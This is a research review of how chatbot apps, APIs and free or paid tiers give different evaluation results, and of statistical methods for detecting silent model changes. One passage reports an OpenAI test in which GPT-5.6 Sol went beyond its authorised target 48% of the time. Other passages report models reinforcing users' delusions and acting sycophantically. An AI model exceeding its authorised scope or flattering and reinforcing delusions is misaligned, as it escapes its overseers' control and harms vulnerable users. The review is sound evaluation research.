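When tests measure behaviour instead of correct answers, the gaps can be much larger and can go in either direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to a user who is drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user. It started from 14 opening messages, such as one from a person who believes that elevators respond to their thoughts, and continued each conversation for 20 turns. Each opening was used with both models, through both the API and the consumer chatbot, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants marked good and bad behaviours in every reply and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

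GPT-4o did far worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Its bad behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or giving harmful advice, added up to 12.7 strength points per turn through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. It also scored 40 times higher in ChatGPT on referring the user to outside help. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, with 1.95 points against 2.26 in ChatGPT, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

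OpenAI documented the two API names as referring to the models then used in ChatGPT. But it had announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive conversations to a different model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happened through the API. Such routing might explain why GPT-4o seemed safer in the app, but the team couldn't test this. The team had only 14 conversations with each model in the app and 14 through the API, and the two graders agreed only moderately. The GPT-4o gap is large enough to hold despite the small sample and the graders' disagreements, and it appeared whichever grader's marks the team used.

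Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a much larger experiment on sycophancy. They collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using the same kind of Reddit disputes as AITA. The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, which fits the AITA results above. DeepSeek was an exception, clearing both sides of the same dispute in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43% in the app.

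Apps and APIs can also differ in what they refuse. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website and answered 25 in every run through the API. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API and 5.5 on the website, where 13 of 15 answers were a bare zero. Gemini 3 Pro instead rated the claim higher on the website, at about 36, than through the API, at 15. The web samples were small because the researchers collected them by hand. The Opus result is the most useful of these for capability testing because it shows that a refusal in an app doesn't mean the model is unable to do the task.

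### Different sources for the same question

The API and the consumer chatbot can both search the web, but they may not find or show the same pages. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real requests for product advice three times each to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and to their APIs. The API request followed the website's answer by a fraction of a second. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs, the two answers shared no source domain.

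Some of that difference is ordinary variation, because the same website also cites different sources when someone repeats a question. The researchers measured overlap as the number of domains two answers shared divided by the number of distinct domains across both. Two answers from the ChatGPT website overlapped by 26.0% on average, while an answer from the website and one from the API overlapped by 12.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 29.8% and 14.8%. The overlap between two website answers was already low, and it was roughly halved when one of them came from the API instead. The repeated website answers were typically about two hours apart, which gave search results more time to change, but they still overlapped more than the website and API answers, which were collected almost simultaneously.

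ChatGPT's website also tended to cite reviews and technology magazines, while its API cited more manufacturers. These differences don't show whether the website or the API gave better advice. The citations may also leave out pages the model read, since the ChatGPT API's searches returned about 37 pages per request and the final answer cited about three.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used ChatGPT while logged out and couldn't verify which model it was running. The website didn't name one, and when they asked the chatbot, it replied "gpt-5.6-luna". They used that model in the API, but a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of which model it runs. Their result compares the two services as a customer would find them, and some of the difference may come from different models.

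### When search changes the result

Wang and colleagues switched tools off to make a fair comparison, but a consumer app normally has them on. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested logged-out ChatGPT and the API with search both off and on. It used 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, and collected 4,812 responses. The model was GPT-5.3 Instant, accessed in the API through the same alias that the Stanford team used.

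| Benchmark | Search | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

With search off, the app scored 2.6 to 2.8 points below the API, a gap similar to the Stanford average. Turning search on lowered accuracy for both, but it lowered the API's accuracy more, enough that the app scored higher on SafetyBench.

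Search is of little help with these questions. Each BBQ question comes with a short story and is about the people in it. When the story doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. Web pages can't supply the missing fact and might lead the model to guess, although Encarnación and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The BBQ result also conflicts with the Stanford one. For the same model name, Wang and colleagues found the app 2.5 points ahead of the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found it 2.8 points behind, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The teams used different question samples, different account types and possibly different model versions behind the alias. A gap of two or three points on one benchmark is too unreliable to apply to another test.

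### How much to allow for the surface

For short questions with fixed answers, asked on a paid account with tools off, a consumer chatbot probably scores two or three points lower than the API would. This estimate is too rough to use as a correction. In the Stanford experiment, excluding AITA, individual gaps ranged from 3 points in the app's favour to 19 points in the API's. In the earlier example of a free app that answered 140 of 200 questions correctly, sampling error alone was six or seven points either way, so the usual gap between the app and the API would be hard to notice. The gap matters more when ranking two systems whose scores are one point apart.

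The app could outscore the API on tasks that need a tool the API request lacks, such as questions about recent events, obscure facts that are easy to look up, and long calculations that the app can run as code. On AA-Omniscience, Haiku scored only 14.1% through the API and 11.6% in the app with search off. The app would probably score much higher than either with search on, but none of these experiments tested that. Testers can also turn on search in the API, which would remove much of the app's advantage, so a fair report has to say which tools each had.

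None of these teams tried long tasks, such as writing and testing a program. Developers usually run such tests through the API with software built to let the model work for hours and check its own results. A plain chat window could trail the API by much more than two or three points on these tasks.

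## Comparisons of free and paid access

The Stanford experiment used only paid accounts, so the gap of two or three points between the app and the API doesn't show how a free user would have scored. Free and paid accounts often run different models, while the app and the API were at least meant to run the same one.

### What a free account gets

ChatGPT's free users are still on the GPT-5.6 Luna model they got in August 2026. In the same update, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they have since moved to a newer model. OpenAI's September announcement of its new flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans but not the free plan.

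Voice conversations differ too. When OpenAI introduced new voice models in July, paid users got GPT-Live-1 by default and free users got GPT-Live-1 mini.

Free ChatGPT accounts have become easier to test in one respect. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), the August update also removed the rate limit on free text conversations. A tester can now type 200 questions into a free account without waiting for a limit to reset, and has less reason to suspect that a smaller model took over partway through. In the Gemini app, reaching a usage limit can still cause a switch to a smaller model.

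The name of a plan does not reliably identify the model. Free users of ChatGPT got GPT-5.3 Instant in March, GPT-5.5 Instant in May and GPT-5.6 Luna in August, so a paper about "free ChatGPT in 2026" could be about any of them. Even the name "GPT-5.6 Luna" was ambiguous in August, because it referred to both the August version in ChatGPT and a July version that stayed in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's safety document for the August release distinguishes the two.

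### Few direct comparisons

Few studies have tested free and paid accounts on the same tasks. TechTarget's *Paid medical chatbots better at health literacy than free ones* covered one that compared the free and paid versions of ChatGPT on readability and health information. That study is too old to show much about the current plans.

Two of the experiments on apps and APIs allow a rough comparison. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.3 Instant without search scored 93.9% in Wang and colleagues' paid ChatGPT accounts and 79.1% in Encarnación and colleagues' logged-out sessions, a gap of about 15 points. About 10 of those points probably come from the teams' different question samples, because their scores differed by about that much through the API (91.5% and 81.9%), where the plan makes no difference. The type of account could explain the other five, but chance or a change in the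 model behind the alias could explain them just as well.

A proper test would ask both accounts the same questions within the same few minutes, and it would need a lot of questions. Suppose a free account gets 70% of 200 questions right and a paid one gets 80%. If the tester treats the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.084$$

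or about 8 points either way, so a gap of 10 points is only just distinguishable from none. Shrinking the margin to 3 points would take about 1,600 questions. Comparing the accounts question by question usually narrows the margin, because both tend to fail on the same hard questions.

### Longer and colder answers

The most detailed recent study of access tiers measured style instead of correctness. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 simulated health conversations, using three OpenAI models to represent different levels of access. Each of the 11 topics, such as back pain, acne and diabetes, had a plain question and a version that mentioned a social media influencer. Every model answered each version 20 times, and software scored the replies.

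| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 227 | 305 | 423 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 26.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| "Length bias" score (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| "Religion bias" score (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The last three rows are approximate, since they add each model's estimated effect to the overall average.

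Scherr concludes that more capable tiers give longer and more readable answers that are also colder and more biased. The study used the API on 5 March 2026 rather than free or paid accounts, and its system prompt required self-help strategies and three website recommendations. GPT-4o represented the free tier, although Scherr says it left that tier on 13 February. By March, the ordinary ChatGPT interface used GPT-5.2-chat, which Scherr calls free in one passage and an advanced tier in another.

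If GPT-5.2-chat is the free model, the paid model's answers are still longer and colder, but its lead in readability shrinks to one point. Nearly all of the improvement in readability came from replacing GPT-4o with a newer generation, which free users would also have received.

The abstract also describes the free tiers as warmer, with the lowest detected bias. That description combines results from two models. GPT-4o was the warmest, but GPT-5.2-chat, the middle model in capability, scored lowest on most of the six bias measures. Bias therefore didn't rise steadily with capability, and on length bias GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the paid flagship.

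The bias scores probably do not measure bias. They come from a small language model that estimates how well a text fits a label and was not trained on examples of biased health advice. It gave answers about topics such as sleep and skin care an average religion bias score of 0.65, which seems implausible. The six bias scores also correlated at between 0.86 and 0.98 across answers on the same topic. Scherr writes that near-perfect correlations would indicate redundancy, but interprets these as biases that occur together. It seems more likely that all six scores measure the same property of the text. Scherr does caution that the scores are associations and not confirmed bias, and suggests checking them against human judgments.

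The result on warmth is more believable but still weak. The sentiment tool rates the emotional tone of words, so an answer that lists more warning signs of a serious illness may score as colder for that reason alone. Answers on the same topic are so alike that, by Scherr's calculation, the 1,320 answers carry about as much information on sentiment as 29 independent ones. The paper also states that no answer reached the recommended readability score of roughly 60 to 80, but the highest score it reports is 70.2.

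### Traits that need not rise with the tier

Scherr's study didn't check whether any answer was medically correct, so it can't show which tier is more capable. It does illustrate that tiers can differ in ways that don't rank one above the other. A provider's stronger model can usually solve whatever its free model can, but it won't necessarily be as warm, as unbiased or as careful with a person in distress. A free-tier result on one of these traits is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound for the paid product.

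A stronger model sometimes behaves much better than a weaker one. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both are models for paying users, so this isn't a comparison of tiers, but it is evidence against a general rule that more capable models behave worse. Evaluators need to measure a trait on both plans to learn how it differs between them.

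### Do free models mislead people about AI?

The entrepreneur Matt Shumer and Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, have argued that free models give people a mistaken idea of what AI can do. Jared Newman replied in Fast Company in February 2026 that the gap between free and paid models is overstated. Both have changed several times since, and I expect the size of the gap to depend mostly on the task.

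Shumer and Mollick are right about the hardest work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems. Someone who saw a free account fail on such a problem and concluded that AI can't do advanced mathematics would be badly wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* recommends Astra for the most demanding projects, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes the cheaper Sol and Luna as less powerful models for common tasks. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, a twentieth of the price of GPT-6 Sol. That price suggests why a company would give a Luna model to people who pay nothing, though it doesn't measure the model's ability.

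Reasoning effort probably widens the gap. OpenAI's safety document for its August models reports that the company ran capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound on what the models could do. Conditions in an ordinary free chat are very different, even when the model name is the same.

Newman's case is stronger for everyday questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to all free users, performed about as well as the company's frontier Thinking models on its most challenging health evaluations. These evaluations use realistic conversations and physician-written scoring guides to assess things like accuracy, asking for missing context and recognising an emergency. If this finding is right, someone who asked free ChatGPT about a lab result in June lost little by not paying.

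This is a company's summary of its own tests, and the comparison is an aggregate, so the average could hide a difference on one kind of question. The other figures in the statement don't compare the plans. Physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those of older models and of other physicians in an evaluation of 3,500 responses. The share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but the share was measured across all health traffic and would fall if free and paid answers improved together.

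The parity also didn't last long. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that when OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, its feature for medical questions, to US adults in July, paid subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol and free users got GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called Sol its strongest health model to date, so free users, who were level with the best paid models in June, were behind them in July even though the free model hadn't changed. The size of the gap is unclear, since "strongest" could describe a small lead or a large one.

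A reader also can't update the June result by looking up the newest Luna scores, because those are for GPT-6 Luna and the free plan in early December had GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated 7 October, covers health, mental health and the treatment of users under 18. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. A good score in either document would show that a small, cheap model can handle health questions well, which supports Newman's general point, but it wouldn't establish how well free ChatGPT handled them in December.

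### When the free product is the right thing to test

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. If a regulator wants to know what advice the public is getting, the tester should use a free account rather than the strongest model at its highest setting. The result is then a direct estimate of what the public gets and doesn't need to be treated as a lower bound on something else.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 with a promise of stronger protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense published in October, explains that the product is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and features, not a separate model. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts it classifies as belonging to teenagers. An API test of the underlying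 model would have missed nearly all of them, including parental alerts, which exist only in the product.

The institute, which is partly funded by the AI industry, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but after the launch it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted. Geoffrey Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives the before-and-after figures from Common Sense's tests. Among replies to prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for a crisis resource, the share that gave a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch. Referrals to a specific health professional also fell, from 68% to 58% of replies, though ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to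 talk to a trusted adult.

Some failures occurred in assigning users to the teen version, before a model answered. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* states that ChatGPT automatically moves people into the teen version if it estimates that they are under 18. Common Sense's testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They gave hints of a younger age, such as middle-school homework, and later said plainly that they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version.

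The parental alerts show that an account's history can matter as much as its plan. Testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, even after explicit talk of suicide or self-harm, but received four on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that the alert system can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account, but Geoffrey Fowler reports failures long after that period. A tester who opened a new account for every trial, which is good practice for a mathematics benchmark, would have received no alerts.

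The fall in hotline referrals from 33% to 23% is harder to interpret than the level after the launch. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests on Plus accounts from 13 July to 17 August, and on a mixture of free and Plus accounts from 25 August to 28 September. OpenAI changed the models on both plans on 6 August, partway through the first period. The drop could therefore come from the teen settings, the new models or the addition of free accounts. The institute says it reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. If the published comparison used only Plus accounts, the addition of free accounts cannot explain the drop, but the change of model still could.

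None of this weakens the finding that teenagers' accounts often got no hotline in September, but to estimate the rate for teenagers in general, the mix of accounts tested has to match the mix of users. Suppose ChatGPT named a hotline in 20% of responses on free accounts and 30% on Plus accounts. A test divided equally between the two would report 25%. If 95% of teenagers were on the free plan and both groups asked equally often, the true rate would be 20.5%. Testers can correct for this without knowing which model answered if they record the plan for every response and report results for each plan separately.

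## Records of fixed model names observed over time

To test whether a model name still leads to the same model, a tester can send it the same requests repeatedly and look for changes. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the record needs a baseline for how much two runs normally differ. The tester also has to choose whether to track the provider's label for its system, the probabilities behind the answers, or the answers themselves.

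### An early comparison

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. It became famous for the apparent decline in GPT-4's performance. The study compared known, dated snapshots, so it did not detect a silent change under one name.

Part of that decline came from the format of the answers. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which kept the automatic judge from running it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version.

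The mathematics result is harder to interpret. The first version of the paper asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, but used only primes. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that neither version was really checking: the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Chen and colleagues' revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Always guessing "prime" would have scored 50% on that set, so the March version must have been doing something better than that. The two results probably differ because the reply left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised paper included easy ones such as 16,450.

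The June version had also stopped writing out its steps when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The March version scored only 59.6% when the prompt did not ask for steps, so most of the fall probably reflects a change in how GPT-4 answered rather than a lost ability. Either way, a user who kept the same prompt would have gotten worse results.

Chen and colleagues compared two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version on an opinion survey, which helps show how much of the change between versions was due to chance. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between March and June.

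### OpenAI's label for its backend

Replies from OpenAI's older API include a field called system_fingerprint. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defines it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI expected its infrastructure updates to change the identifier perhaps "a few times a year", and it also changes when the user alters the request.

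Ristea and Mavroudis collected these labels from 11 March to 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100, using one US account, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed (a number meant to make sampling repeatable). They collected 11,600 labels for each name, or 69,600 in total.

| Name | Type | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
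| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the six are dated snapshots, and the most common fingerprint for each appeared in less than a fifth of its replies. By OpenAI's definition of the fingerprint field, requests to one snapshot name therefore reached dozens of configurations within two months.

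A new fingerprint doesn't show that the weights changed, or even that any answer did. The fingerprint covers hardware and software too, and in *Advanced usage*, OpenAI warns only that users "may see different outputs" when it changes. OpenAI probably spread requests over many groups of machines with slightly different settings, as it is very unlikely to have made 129 versions of the August 2024 model in two months. In the forum thread *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported that 100 calls to gpt-4-turbo in April 2024 returned four fingerprints, 54, 32, 10 and 4 times, which fits this explanation. Ristea and Mavroudis regard this variation as noise, which a method for recognising a model by its behaviour must tolerate without reporting a new model.

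The fingerprints were more informative about aliases. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which matches OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. But testers cannot count on having this evidence in future, because OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and omits it from its newer Responses API.

### Tracking the probabilities

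A benchmark would be a more direct check, but running one continuously is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes a much cheaper check that uses the probabilities some APIs return with each token.

Their monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because servers process requests in batches and different machines do the arithmetic slightly differently. The method therefore compares averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ in an earlier set of replies and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ is its average in a later set, the test statistic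 is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of distinct tokens in the two sets. To judge whether $S$ is large, the software pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates $S$, many times over. If hardly any random split gives a value as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

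In a test on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, comparing log-probabilities could often detect a copy that had received a single step of extra training. The method scored 0.915 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of altered and unaltered models. Repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the log-probability method may not be more accurate. It is clearly cheaper, since hourly checks of GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

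The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (a model name at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They had no record of the true changes to check against, so they used a strict rule, counting a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions showed the same change.

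No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the team asked about the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new server software, so some of the changes may have been harmless. In one case at the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the software that converts between text and tokens had changed.

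All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues stress this because people might expect such models to be more stable. However, about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mostly serve open-weight models, which makes the imbalance less surprising.

The monitor found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. If they had changed at the other providers' average rate, it would have found about seven. One of the 19, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, stayed steady from June to December 2025. A few months later, the same snapshot returned 129 fingerprints in the study by Ristea and Mavroudis. The two periods don't overlap, and the monitor's strict rule would have missed small shifts, but this suggests that the backend fingerprint can change constantly while the model's behaviour barely changes. The monitor did find a change in gpt-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

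### Prompts with two tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, so they developed a second method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), that needs only the text of the reply (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

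A tie is useful because of how temperature works. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the model's internal scores for them and $T$ is the temperature. At a tie, $\Delta$ is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose an update moves the gap to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. An ordinary prompt has a clear favourite, which wins at low temperature both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this: as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become impossible to detect with ordinary prompts and, with almost no exceptions, ever easier to detect with tied ones.

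The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those whose first token varies. For most of the APIs, this took fewer than 1,500 requests per border input.
2. Ask five of the border inputs 50 times each, and record how often each first token appears.
3. At every later check, ask each of the five three times. Measure how far the new shares $Q$ are from the reference shares $P$ with the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|$, which is 0 if the shares match and 1 if the two sets have no token in common.
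4. Average the five distances. A lasting rise above 0.5 counts as a change.

A single check of one prompt would be an unreliable way to detect a model change. Even if the model is unchanged, when two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all give the same token a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore averaged over several prompts, and in the field they counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

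Daily B3IT checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. That is more than two per endpoint per year, well above the rate in the log-probability study, but eight events in three weeks are too few to show that providers had become less stable. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, or $2.20 at GPT-4.1's higher prices. At that budget, B3IT scored 0.9 on altered copies of small models, compared with 0.61 for the next-best method that uses only text.

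Neither method covers the newest models well. B3IT failed on two gpt-oss endpoints at Amazon because the host hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced. Neither method would work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't offer token probabilities or a custom temperature. Both methods can also show only that something changed. Identifying the new model requires comparing it with a reference model.

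### A name that led to a different model

One of the eight changes has a clear explanation. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes the switch as silent "though with a public announcement". Together AI had published it in its changelog, but a script using the old name would have kept working and received answers from the new model.

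Under the policy on Together AI's *Deprecations* page, the company redirects a name after three days' notice if the new model is an upgrade within the same lineage with strongly compatible behavior. If the capabilities are materially different, customers have to switch names themselves. Together AI put the Mistral change in the first group, as "Same lineage, upgraded version". That classification is generous for the purpose of measuring capability, since a model twice the size could easily score differently. Customers who want an original model can pay to run it on dedicated hardware.

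Together AI also redirects DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. The "0324" is a release date, so a reader would reasonably assume the name refers to a fixed snapshot. B3IT flagged changes under the same name at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and Chauvin and colleagues suspect a similar swap there.

### Different models with nearly the same score

A tester who cannot use either method might rerun a benchmark, but a similar average score does not show that the model is unchanged. Cacioli (2026) demonstrates this in *Beyond the Mean* by asking two pairs of small open-weight models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the academic benchmark MMLU-Pro, ten times each. The average rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3.

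Many more answers changed than those averages suggest. By Cacioli's measure, Qwen 3 did better than its predecessor on 306 questions and worse on 254. The measure comes from clinical psychology, where it separates patients who have really improved from those whose scores merely fluctuate:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct answers to one question from the old and new models, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is an estimate of the noise in their difference. A question counts as changed if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In practice, this requires a difference of at least two correct answers out of ten.

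That threshold is too low for questions of middling difficulty. If both versions had a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores on it would differ by two or more out of ten about half the time by chance. The threshold is too low because Cacioli uses one noise estimate for all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Shifts of four or more out of ten are much more reliable evidence. Cacioli's figures imply that about 15% of all questions shifted that much between the Llama versions and about 24% between the Qwen versions. The Llama figure is less certain because the paper gives two totals for changed Llama questions, 426 and 591, and the 15% is based on the lower.

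The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at economics, law and psychology, and Qwen 3 got worse at law but better at the other three. A physicist who upgraded to Llama 3.1 because of its higher average would have got a worse model for physics.

Asking each question once is a weak check for changes between versions, even when results are compared question by question. Cacioli classed 425 questions as changed between the Llama versions, but when each version answered once at temperature 0, both were right or both were wrong on 179 of them.

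All four models are small, and Cacioli ran them in compressed form. The updates were also openly announced new versions, so the percentages can't be used to predict what an unannounced update to a leading model would do. They do show that two different models can score within two or three points of each other. With 200 questions, sampling error is six or seven points either way, so a tester comparing averages would probably have missed both updates. GPT-4's medical exam results in 2023 followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling by about four points while 12.2% of the answers changed.

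### A cheap check for an ordinary test

For every reply, the tester can save the date and time, the model name requested, and any identifier returned, such as the "model" field or the label shown in the app. If the provider later announces that it has redirected the name to a different model, the tester can use these records to tell which replies came before the change.

The second is to ask a fixed set of questions just before and just after the main test. This works in a consumer app, where the tester can see neither probabilities nor temperature. About 20 questions seem enough to catch a change of model as large as the ones Cacioli studied. If 15% of questions shift strongly, the chance that a random set of 20 contains none of them is $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%. With ten questions, it would be about 20%.

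Each question needs several repeats, say five, in new chats with memory off and the same settings. Running the whole set twice before the test begins also helps, because the difference between those two runs is the baseline. With 20 questions asked five times each, three runs take 300 requests. The tester then compares the share of correct answers for each question, and can use the shuffling method from log-probability tracking to judge whether the later run differs by more than chance.

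If the two runs differ, the tester should report the test results by date instead of pooling them, and look for an announcement that explains the difference. If they don't, a large and lasting change is unlikely, but the tester could have missed a small change or a fault that began and ended between the runs. For a test that lasts several days, repeating the set of 100 requests daily makes it less likely that such a fault goes unnoticed.

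## Statistical tests of which model is answering

To identify the model behind a service, rather than only detect a change, researchers compare its answers with those of known models. Some tests pick out which of several known models is answering, some check whether a service matches a trusted copy of the model it advertises, and others check whether every request gets the same model. These tests can lead to different conclusions. A service may resemble GPT-4o more than any other candidate without being GPT-4o, and it may match a trusted copy on average while sending one request in twenty to a cheaper model.

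### Choosing from a list of known models

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) describe LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. They wanted questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers the same way when its system prompt or temperature changes. They searched about 50 candidates and picked the eight that worked best together. The candidates included questions about the model's training, requests that safety-trained models refuse, and sentences that mix several languages.

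They also included "Who created you?" because even a false name helps identify a model that gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini, for example, called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi.

An embedding model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight pairs and picks one of 42 model versions. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on answers from each model under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and prompting method, and tested it with system prompts left out of training. Its accuracy was 95.3% with all eight questions and about 90% with three. Accuracy was lowest for Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because the network confused that model with fine-tuned versions of it.

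This network has to choose one of its 42 labels, even if the service runs a model that is not among them. A second version of the tool produces a signature that the tester compares with a library, so testers can add new models without retraining the tool. It correctly identified 91% of the models it had trained on and 81% of those it had not. The 81% figure is more relevant today because the original 42 models date from 2024 or earlier. Another check, for whether a model is missing from the library, was right about 82% of the time.

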